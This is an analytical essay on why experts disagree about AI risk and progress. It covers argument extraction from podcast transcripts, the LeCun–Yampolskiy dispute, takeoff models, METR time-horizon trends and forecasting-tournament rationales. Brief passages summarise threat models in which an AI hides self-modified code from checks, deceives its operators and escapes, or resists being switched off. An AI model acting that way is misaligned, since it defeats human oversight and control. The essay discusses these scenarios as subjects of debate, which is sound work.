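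Comparing topics partly avoids this problem, because the same method produced all the results. In the debate about jobs, forecasts account for 47.8% of roots but 18.9% of premises. Optimists expect new jobs to replace lost ones, as they have in the past, while pessimists expect AI to break that pattern. In the debate about AI companions, values account for 29.6% of roots, far more than for extinction or jobs. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited data showing that 80% of its conversations make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected that he values real human interaction more. The companionship sample is small, and values also make up about a quarter of the premises there, so they aren't significantly overrepresented among the roots. Still, the method can evidently detect conflicts over values, which makes their scarcity in the extinction debate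 more believable.

The transcripts also contain an exception to the rule that profession hardly matters. Across all topics, industry leaders had less than half the odds academics had of reaching a pessimistic rather than an optimistic conclusion (the coefficients in *Why They Disagree* imply an odds ratio of about 0.45). But these are attitudes expressed in public toward many kinds of risk, from bias to unemployment, and executives on a popular podcast have different incentives from LEAP's panelists.

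### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

LeCun puts the danger below 1% and Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, so they are a good test of the method. They appeared on the podcast separately. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development will keep them manageable. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

LeCun expects AI to progress gradually, with systems as smart as a cat first and smarter ones later, and developers adding guardrails at each stage. Engineers made jet engines safe this way, refining designs over decades without a general theory of safety. He also expects many companies to build AI at once, so that good systems can stop rogue ones. A personal AI assistant, for example, could block another AI's attempts at manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

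Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, while the software rewrites itself and malicious people interfere with it. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code where no one can check them. Victims of a cybersecurity mistake can recover, but no one could recover from a mistake that caused extinction.

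The models found seven conflicts between these arguments and classified three as roots.

| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI will keep improving, modify itself and meet malicious actors | Forecast | Yes |
| Good AIs can be used against rogue ones | Existential failures allow no second chance | Cause | Yes |
| Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs | Existential failures allow no second chance | Fact | Yes |
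| Developers can add guardrails step by step | Lasting safety requires software without bugs | Cause | No |
| Some kinds of AI can have built-in rules such as "obey humans" | Verification never reaches certainty | Fact | No |
| Better AI is more controllable | AI that modifies itself can escape any guarantee | Cause | No |
| AI safety is like making better jet engines | AI safety is like perpetual motion | Cause | No |

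According to the models, the last four conflicts would disappear if the two men agreed about whether progress will be gradual. That seems doubtful, because Yampolskiy could accept that superintelligence will take decades and still think verification never reaches certainty. Gradual progress is also compatible with self-modifying AI, so the first conflict is less direct than it appears in the table. The other two roots both depend on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. If LeCun accepted that premise, he would have to give up or weaken both of his claims. A human reader might well reduce the seven conflicts to different roots, such as whether the first serious failure would be survivable and whether anything short of a guarantee is good enough.

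Even the two conclusions may be compatible. Suppose that humans lose control of AI with a probability of 0.1% each year. LeCun could reasonably call that manageable. Over a century, though, the chance of losing control at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

and Yampolskiy could reasonably say that this is not permanent safety. Someone who believed both conclusions would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values, and the models recorded no conflict over values between these two. LeCun and Yampolskiy must also disagree about the size of the risk, since no tolerance for danger turns 1% into 99%. But neither argument, as the models extracted it, contains a probability, so comparing the arguments can't explain a gap that large.

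Another pair in the study disagrees about what counts as an argument. Marc Andreessen called warnings of extinction untestable speculation, while Eliezer Yudkowsky described specific steps by which an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The researchers acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. When the models labeled a conflict as one about justification, the researchers mostly reclassified it as one about values.

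### How reliable the extraction is

Two doctoral students read 30 of the summaries and extracted the arguments themselves before checking the models' work. Both accepted 196 of the models' 200 arguments without reservation, and neither found anything invented. In an earlier version, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. These results are good evidence that the models can find premises in a summary, including premises the guest left unstated. But models also wrote the summaries, which the students did not check against the transcripts.

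Small changes in a summary can misrepresent someone's position. In the debate that Patel published in November 2026, he introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but that he doesn't think we will probably all be dead. Although Patel knows the subject well, his summary left out the condition and changed the outcome from loss of control to death.

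The researchers report no human check of the later steps, in which the models found conflicts and identified roots. DeepSeek and Claude both found the final conflict in 74% of cases on extinction, and agreed on its exact location in 60%. Both matched the final decision about whether a conflict was a root in 72.5%. The percentages for each type could therefore be off by several points beyond the statistical uncertainty. The statistical intervals may also be somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats several conclusions by one guest as independent. These errors are probably too small to explain the excess of forecasts among the roots.

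Relying on one podcast creates other problems. Fridman chooses his guests, and the method sometimes compares a statement from 2018 with one from 2026, although the technology changed greatly between those years. Two guests who would have agreed on any given day could therefore appear to disagree. Guests also choose arguments that will work for an audience. The psychologist Steven Pinker declined a public debate about AI partly for this reason. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argues that formal debates reduce complex issues to two sides and reward clever put-downs. A long interview is less adversarial, but guests are still performing for an audience, and the researchers make no claims about what guests privately think.

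### One quantity or many skills

Priors about intelligence are the driver of disagreement that shows most clearly in the transcripts, because many of the causal disputes depend on what intelligence is. The most common pessimistic argument about extinction, made by 12 guests, is that AI will become vastly more capable while pursuing goals that have no place for people. This argument depends on the assumption that capability can keep rising in all domains. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10 guests, is that today's progress is narrow and shows no credible path to superintelligence.

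Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in the autumn of 2026. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may exterminate humanity, and has put the probability of such an outcome between one in five and one in three. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

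Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that his argument depends only on this. He adds that intellectual abilities correlate in humans, rats and other animals. They seem to correlate in AI too, since the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

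Such correlations don't prove that intelligence is one quantity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many separate abilities can produce the same pattern. Suppose people had 100 small skills that varied independently, and each test drew on a random 50 of them. Any two tests would share about 25 skills, so their scores would correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though no single quantity existed.

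Alexander could accept this with little change to his argument. If many separate skills all improve whenever companies add data and computing power, AI will still overtake people at one task after another. The two views differ mainly in what they imply about skills that nobody trains. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI companies were teaching models skills one at a time, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if the companies were close to building a machine that learns as people do. Patel has since moved his forecast much earlier, but his observation suggests a test. Researchers could give successive models tasks that did not exist during training and see whether scores rise as quickly as on familiar tasks.

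Alexander also goes through Pinker's past statements. In 2022 both took part in a discussion about why GPT-3 failed at simple problems, such as counting two trophies and then one more. By Alexander's account, he expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the autumn of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These results count heavily against Pinker's doubts about scaling but less against his view of intelligence, because someone who thinks of intelligence as many skills can add mathematics to the list of skills machines have acquired. Such a person gives the Navier–Stokes result a likelihood ratio near 1 and so has little reason to update. But this view is little use for forecasting the next achievement if it fits every new one equally well.

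Other critics reject the concept of intelligence more broadly. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) argues that no one has justified treating intelligence as an amount, and notes that Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter once collected about 70 definitions of it. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), thinks that a mind requires a point of view, which a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once seems to lack. Even if he is right, a system without a point of view could still design a better chip. Such doubts needn't affect anyone's forecast of what AI will do, which may be one reason definitions make up only 4% of the roots in the extinction debate.

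### Emergence or design

People who agree that AI will become very capable can still disagree about what goals it will have. Koçak and colleagues describe the central tension in the extinction debate as one between design, where AI is a product whose behavior its makers can anticipate, and emergence, where abilities and failures appear that nobody foresaw.

LeCun sides with design, arguing that the desire to dominate comes from evolution in social species and that developers have no reason to build it into machines. Five guests made arguments like this. Pessimists answer that instrumental convergence would lead an AI to resist being switched off even without evolved instincts.

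Four other guests were optimistic for a different reason. They argued that a system intelligent enough to destroy the world would also be intelligent enough to weigh competing goals and reason about ethics. Their view that intelligence itself leads to good motives is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that it comes with no particular motives, so designers can choose them. If LeCun is right, a careless designer could build a brilliant machine with terrible goals. A survey that measured only how worried people are about extinction would group these guests with LeCun, even though their theories of intelligence differ.

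LeCun's low estimate of the danger also depends partly on a prediction about which technology will succeed. He says developers can build rules such as "obey humans" into what he calls objective-driven AI, but not into large language models. If companies reach superintelligence by improving language models, this part of his argument does not apply.

The same issue came up between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Patel says an important crux is how well future AIs will treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Even if they agree that today's models are friendly, someone who believes in design can take this as evidence that training works, while someone who believes in emergence thinks the behavior of a weak system reveals little about a much stronger one.

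### How much room there is above human level

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* debating how fast AI could progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, yet only humans build rockets. He concluded that modest improvements in a mind's design might have enormous effects, and that an AI that could improve its own design might get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or less. Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from a huge stock of specific knowledge. He spoke well of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Such knowledge accumulates slowly and spreads between competitors, so he expected the whole economy to speed up and no single project to take over.

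Neither man's view fully fits today's AI. Language models absorb vast amounts of human knowledge, and several companies have stayed close to one another, as Hanson would expect. But the models acquired that knowledge through a fairly simple and general learning method, and Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc looks misplaced. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between the two men in 2011. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, says the firm planned a new panel on the same question for October 2026, with Erdil and Kokotajlo among the speakers.

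In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, who expected more continuous progress. Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so that ability could jump once selection began to favor it. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so he argued that a slightly weaker but already valuable system should precede each powerful one. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought the economy might look fairly normal until shortly before the end.

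Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events on which their forecasts differed. They eventually settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a chance of about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. If the two numbers reflect what each theory implied, this result was about twice as likely under Yudkowsky's theory as under Christiano's. An observer who had put the odds of Yudkowsky's theory against Christiano's at 1 to 4 should then have moved to 1 to 2. The result did little to settle their larger dispute, even though both men had thought it unlikely.

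Continuous progress can still be fast. According to Patel, by November 2026 Christiano believed that even an AI trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave people little chance of competing with it or controlling it. In his debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil said he disagreed with both Kokotajlo and Christiano because they expect more than he does from a software-only singularity. This is an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world, and it might produce about ten years of progress in six months.

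A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of its efficiency takes a year. It can then do twice as much research per year. If the second doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the first, it takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 years. If each later doubling also requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the third takes 0.56 years, and even an endless series of doublings would take only

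1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 years

If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 1.5 years and the third takes 2.25, so progress slows. The outcome depends on whether the required research grows by more or less than a factor of two with each doubling.

In the fast case, the first seven doublings take about three and a half years and the next ten take about six months. Those ten would have taken ten years at the original pace, so the fast case matches Erdil's description. But by then the software's efficiency has doubled 17 times, to about 130,000 times its starting level. If the limit were 1,000 times the starting level, progress would stop after about ten doublings, only three of them in the fast period. An intelligence explosion therefore needs a lot of room for improvement as well as a strong feedback loop.

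Alexander argues that progress will level off eventually, but that we have no good reason to expect this at any particular point, including just below human ability. That is a fair reply to anyone who is sure AI will stop there, but it doesn't show that the limit is a thousand or a hundred thousand times higher, and the difference matters in this model.

Pinker's point about experiments applies to AI research too. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, which uses chips, so twice as many good ideas may not lead to twice as much progress. Suppose that doubling the software's efficiency speeds up research by a factor of only 1.4. Then even in the fast case the second doubling takes 1.5/1.4 = 1.07 years, and the cycle slows down. Erdil thinks the available evidence doesn't justify much confidence in the software-only scenario. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that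 companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that. Measuring how much harder each improvement is than the last could narrow this disagreement, so it is easier to resolve than one about the nature of intelligence.

### Rival views of history

Several of these arguments rely on history. LeCun expects countermeasures because they followed earlier inventions, and optimists about jobs expect new work because it appeared before. Fisher and Severini argue that much of the dispute about transformative AI comes from contrasting views of how technology develops over time. They say people disagree about whether intelligence is possible outside biology, which time frame suits predictions about technology, and what path technology follows in the long run.

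The belief that technology accelerates toward a dramatic break is much older than AI. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams generalized from the growth of coal production to a "Law of Acceleration", and he later predicted that progress would become almost vertical by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil, more carefully, accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over and grows even faster, so overall progress remains exponential.

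Kurzweil's theory is hard to refute. If language models stopped improving tomorrow, he could say that the technology that succeeds them will continue the trend. A skeptic who expects an S-curve is similarly hard to refute, since a few more years of rapid growth may only mean that the ceiling is higher. Both can accept every fact about the history of technology and still disagree about whether to look at single inventions or at the whole sequence.

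The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a transformation, but only if current technological trends continued and superintelligence was possible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain. Someone who gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of a transformation at 64%, and could lower that figure if either condition began to look doubtful.

Belief in a coming transformation can also help bring it about. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantage of having superintelligent machines would be so great that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini add that believing in such a future itself creates pressure to get there first. If a company's leaders invest heavily because they expect transformative AI soon, and the investment speeds up progress, their forecast will look more accurate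 than if they had not acted on it.

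## Written reasons for forecasts: trust in trends against base rates

LEAP's panelists answer the same questions with the same background data and explain their answers in writing, whereas podcast guests pick their own topics and may never discuss the same evidence. In the first three waves, participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales, including about 460,000 from experts. Murphy and colleagues compared the reasons given for high and low forecasts. High forecasters mostly extended a recent trend, while low forecasters expected the trend to slow or pointed to technologies that had taken longer than promised.

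### Opposite readings of the same numbers

FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best AI score was 19% when the panel forecast future scores. Experts with high forecasts cited recent jumps of about five points every couple of months. One of them expected the jumps to grow as scores neared 50%, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. Panelists with low forecasts also cited the S-curve, but thought the fastest progress was over and the curve would soon flatten.

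The two sides agreed about the shape of the curve and disagreed about where AI was on it. A standard S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling. If the ceiling is a perfect score, progress should speed up until 50%, as the high forecaster wrote. For the fastest progress to be over at 19%, the ceiling would have to be below 38%. Nobody could have inferred such a ceiling from the scores, but someone might believe in it because current models can't solve the harder problems at all. Many low forecasters did doubt that more computing time would overcome the limits of the models' architecture.

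The question about self-driving cars shows how a small disagreement about growth can become a large one about outcomes. These cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. High forecasters noted that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was more than doubling every year. If the share doubles once a year for six years, it reaches

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17%

by the end of 2030, close to the median expert's 20%. Low forecasters emphasized the industry's record of overpromising. They also argued that companies have to adapt the technology to each region, so progress in Phoenix doesn't carry over easily to New York or Boston. The middle half of experts gave central forecasts between 10% and 40%. The share will reach 10% if it doubles every 14 months and 40% if it doubles every ten.

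Forecasters who expected slower AI progress cited energy, the cost of computing and a shortage of good training data. Many thought that even moderate progress would require a new kind of architecture, which they didn't expect soon. Some forecasters also disagreed about how much progress AI had made recently. One expert thought nothing since the release of ChatGPT justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another called the progress since that release immense.

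The median expert's forecasts followed some trends but not others. The share of scientific papers that engage with AI roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022, to about 3%. If it kept tripling every four years, it would reach 27% in 2030, and the median expert expected slightly more. On FrontierMath, a gain of five percentage points every two months would have taken the score from 19% to 75% in about two years, but the median expert did not expect 75% until the end of 2030.

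### Two curves through the same points

An invented example shows how little early data can say about a ceiling. Suppose that once a year researchers measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, and get 1 minute, 10 minutes, 70 minutes and 600 minutes. They fit an exponential, and also a logistic curve (the standard S-curve) with a ceiling of 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. With *t* as the number of years since the first measurement, the least-squares fits in minutes are

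exponential: 1.07 × 8.28ᵗ

logistic: 6,000 / (1 + 5,722 × e^(−2.146*t*))

| Year | Measured | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 1.07 minutes | 1.05 minutes |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| 2 | 70 minutes | 73 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 3 | 600 minutes | 607 minutes | 591 minutes |
| 4 | | 84 hours | 48 hours |
| 5 | | 690 hours | 89 hours |
| 8 | | 390,000 hours | 100 hours |

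Over the measured years, the exponential and logistic curves are never more than 4% apart, and each misses at least one measurement by 10% or more, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Five years after the last measurement, they differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. The exponential predicts AI that completes projects that would take one person almost 200 years of full-time work, while the logistic predicts projects that would take two and a half weeks.

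The researchers had to choose the ceiling themselves, and 1,000 hours would have fitted the data about as well as 100. A forecast that seems to rest on data alone can therefore depend on a prior. Anyone who extends the exponential also assumes that any ceiling is too far away to matter.

More data would eventually help. After one more year, the two predictions differ by less than a factor of two, which a noisy measurement could miss, but after two years they differ by a factor of eight. If the exponential prediction holds, a skeptic can still propose a ceiling of 1,000 hours, but at this rate of growth, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the test by only about 13 months.

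### METR's measure of task length

LEAP's high forecasters cited, among other trends, METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR typically has about four software engineers attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI model on the tasks several times, ignoring how long the model takes.

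As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, it assumes that a model's chance *p* of completing a task that takes people time *t* follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

where METR estimates *a* and *b* for each model. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left side by *b*. The model's time horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%. Suppose that *b* is 0.7 and the horizon is 16 hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Since 1.39/0.7 is about 2, the task has to be shorter by two halvings, so the model's 80% horizon is only four hours.

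In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The recent rate multiplies the horizon by 6.9 each year and by about 15,600 over five years, compared with 3.6 and about 620 for the longer-period rate. Starting from 12 hours, roughly the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon in early 2031 would be more than 90 years of full-time work at the recent rate and less than four years at the older one. Two people who both trust the trend can therefore disagree by a factor of 25 because they measure it from different years.

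People who differ in their trust in trends should disagree mainly about the more distant future, and a LEAP wave from April and May 2026 fits this pattern. METR's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. But the groups' dates for reaching eight hours ranged from 2028 to 2037, with experts at 2030. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the median expert seems to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow.

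This modestly supports the hypothesis. The figures are group medians, which can hide how individuals reason, and any disagreement about a growth rate, whatever its source, produces larger gaps at longer horizons.

### What critics of the trend dispute

The curve's shape is uncertain even for people who accept every measurement. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of growth to METR's data, including one that levels off, and found that they fit equally well. The 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with one form of faster-than-exponential growth.

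Another criticism is that the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of 228 tasks is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is so much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then may have come from crossing this easier range. They don't dispute the exponential growth itself, and they point out that the method doesn't build it in, because horizons are calculated without using release dates.

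Measurement error is large, but much of it hardly affects the trend. METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models because few tasks in its suite are still hard for them. In another post, METR (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would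 arise if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks.

The most serious doubts concern what the tasks represent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite were single steps that take people between one and 30 seconds, and argues that METR's headline should have been its results on more realistic tasks. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually. According to Epoch AI, the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, although AI could already search texts that would take a person days to read.

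In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Companies can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but this is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction. A skeptic can therefore accept the whole trend for software and still doubt that it applies to research.

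In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data on work inside AI companies, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon Naam derives for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one he derives for Google. If real-world horizons were 33 times shorter but grew equally fast, they would be about five doublings behind, or 22 months at 131 days per doubling. That delay would hardly matter to someone forecasting transformative AI in 2040. Slower growth would matter far more, and Naam argues that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, the gap will keep widening.

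Evidence on whether progress is slowing would help decide between the curves. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, and saw no strong diminishing returns. That counts against a nearby ceiling, but outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

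### When trends hold and when they break

One advantage of trend extrapolation over cleverer methods is that it doesn't require a correct theory of why progress happens. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that larger training runs might push METR's 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. That didn't happen, and progress was only somewhat faster than the historical trend.

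But a forecast that stays close to the long-run trend can also be too low. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how, less than two months later, a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

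Someone who expected the trends in computer chips to continue in 2004 would have been right about transistor counts but wrong about clock speed. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, despite repeated predictions that the growth was about to end. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, also grew exponentially for decades. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from roughly 100 million cycles a second in 1994 to 3.8 billion in 2004. At that rate, they would have reached more than 140 billion by 2014, but the figure was still only about 4 billion because faster chips produced too much heat.

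The example also supports the low forecasters who cite physical limits, since heat was a specific obstacle that engineers could measure. "Energy will be the chief bottleneck" is a useful reason if it comes with an estimate of how much energy AI needs and when supplies will run short. Without that estimate, it gives us little basis for judging whether the trend will end in 2027 or 2040. The claim that AI needs a new architecture has the same weakness.

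Extrapolating trends also involves judgment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind *AI 2027*, defends extrapolating trends and modeling what drives them as a way to be less unprepared. It also reports that improvements to the group's model had shifted its median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years since April 2025, and had affected the group's views more than new evidence had.

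### Choosing the comparison

A base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable. Self-driving cars belong both to the class of technologies that executives promised too early and to the class of technologies that improve quickly once customers use them. In LEAP, forecasters who gave low estimates used the first class, and those who gave high estimates used the second. Both patterns are real, and there is no statistical rule for choosing between them.

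Trends raise the same difficulty, because a general trust in them can't explain which of two conflicting trends a person will follow. Experts who expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow cited historical precedent, since employment had adapted to earlier technologies. Those with low forecasts thought that AI's speed and its ability to do mental work made the precedent a poor guide. The median expert expected these jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that a recent linear trend implied. Someone who expects AI to replace office workers is extending the trend in AI and predicting a break in the trend in employment, while someone who expects little change may be doing the reverse.

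The question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows how much the comparison can matter. In 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. Low forecasters noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them. High forecasters mostly did not mention base rates. They most often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. That problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which an OpenAI model has since solved.

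Both sides also chose which authorities to believe. Most low forecasters didn't mention DeepMind's statement, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. High forecasters cited gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician with a low forecast replied that gifted students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

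Taken literally, the low forecasters' base rate isn't very low. One solution in 25 years is 0.04 a year, or 0.6 expected solutions in the 15 years to 2040. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 45%

This includes solutions found without any help from AI, so the chance of a solution with substantial AI help would be lower. But the calculation assumes that AI doesn't make solutions more frequent, which is the point in dispute.

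Suppose a forecaster counts only solutions by AI, of which there were none in 2025. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for events that have not happened yet, assumes a constant but unknown chance each year, with every value equally likely at the start. After *n* years without a success, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If the forecaster counts from 2000, when the institute published the list, *n* is 25 and the chance is 15/41, or 37%. Someone who thinks AI had no real opportunity before ChatGPT might set *n* at 3, which gives 15/19, or 79%. Changing only the starting year covers almost the whole range of answers from the middle half of LEAP's experts (30% to 81%). Neither calculation uses any information about how good AI is at mathematics.

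Laplace's rule tends to give rare events high probabilities, and there is no sign that panelists used it. A forecaster can reduce the problem by averaging several reference classes, but still has to decide which ones to include and how to weight them.

### Reasons written after the number

None of this shows that panelists based their forecasts on the reasons they wrote. A panelist may feel that 80% sounds right and then look for an argument. The median expert spent roughly eight minutes per question, including the background reading, and the average rationale was 92 words long. Even if they had all started from a hunch, panelists with high forecasts would probably mention recent progress and those with low forecasts would probably mention obstacles, because readers expect those arguments.

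People can also make similar forecasts for incompatible reasons. In a later wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some forecasters attributed high company valuations and rapid data center construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without larger workforces. The two groups would react in opposite ways to the same news about profits.

LEAP could test whether panelists use the background data as their rationales suggest. When it asked about work hours assisted by generative AI, it showed everyone a baseline of 2% from an early version of a study. The revised version implied about 4.1%. If LEAP had shown each figure to a random half of the panel, people who extend growth from the baseline should have given forecasts about twice as high after seeing the larger figure. People who had already settled on a number would have given much the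 same forecast either way, and would probably have written a rationale to fit it.

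## Adversarial collaborations: what structured argument changed

Participants in an adversarial collaboration have to defend their views, unlike panelists who only write rationales. This shows whether they change their forecasts after hearing the other side's best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute organized two long exchanges of this kind about AI risk, a tournament in 2022 and a smaller collaboration in 2023. Neither changed the two sides' forecasts much.

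### A tournament that paid for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general (threats to the survival of humanity). They forecast the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100, along with dozens of nearer-term events.

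Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued for also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The tournament applied this idea by paying bonuses to people who predicted the other participants' forecasts accurately and wrote persuasive rationales. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process designed to reward rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

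The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity) by 2100 and a 3% chance that it will cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts also expected more danger from other sources than superforecasters did, but the gap was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

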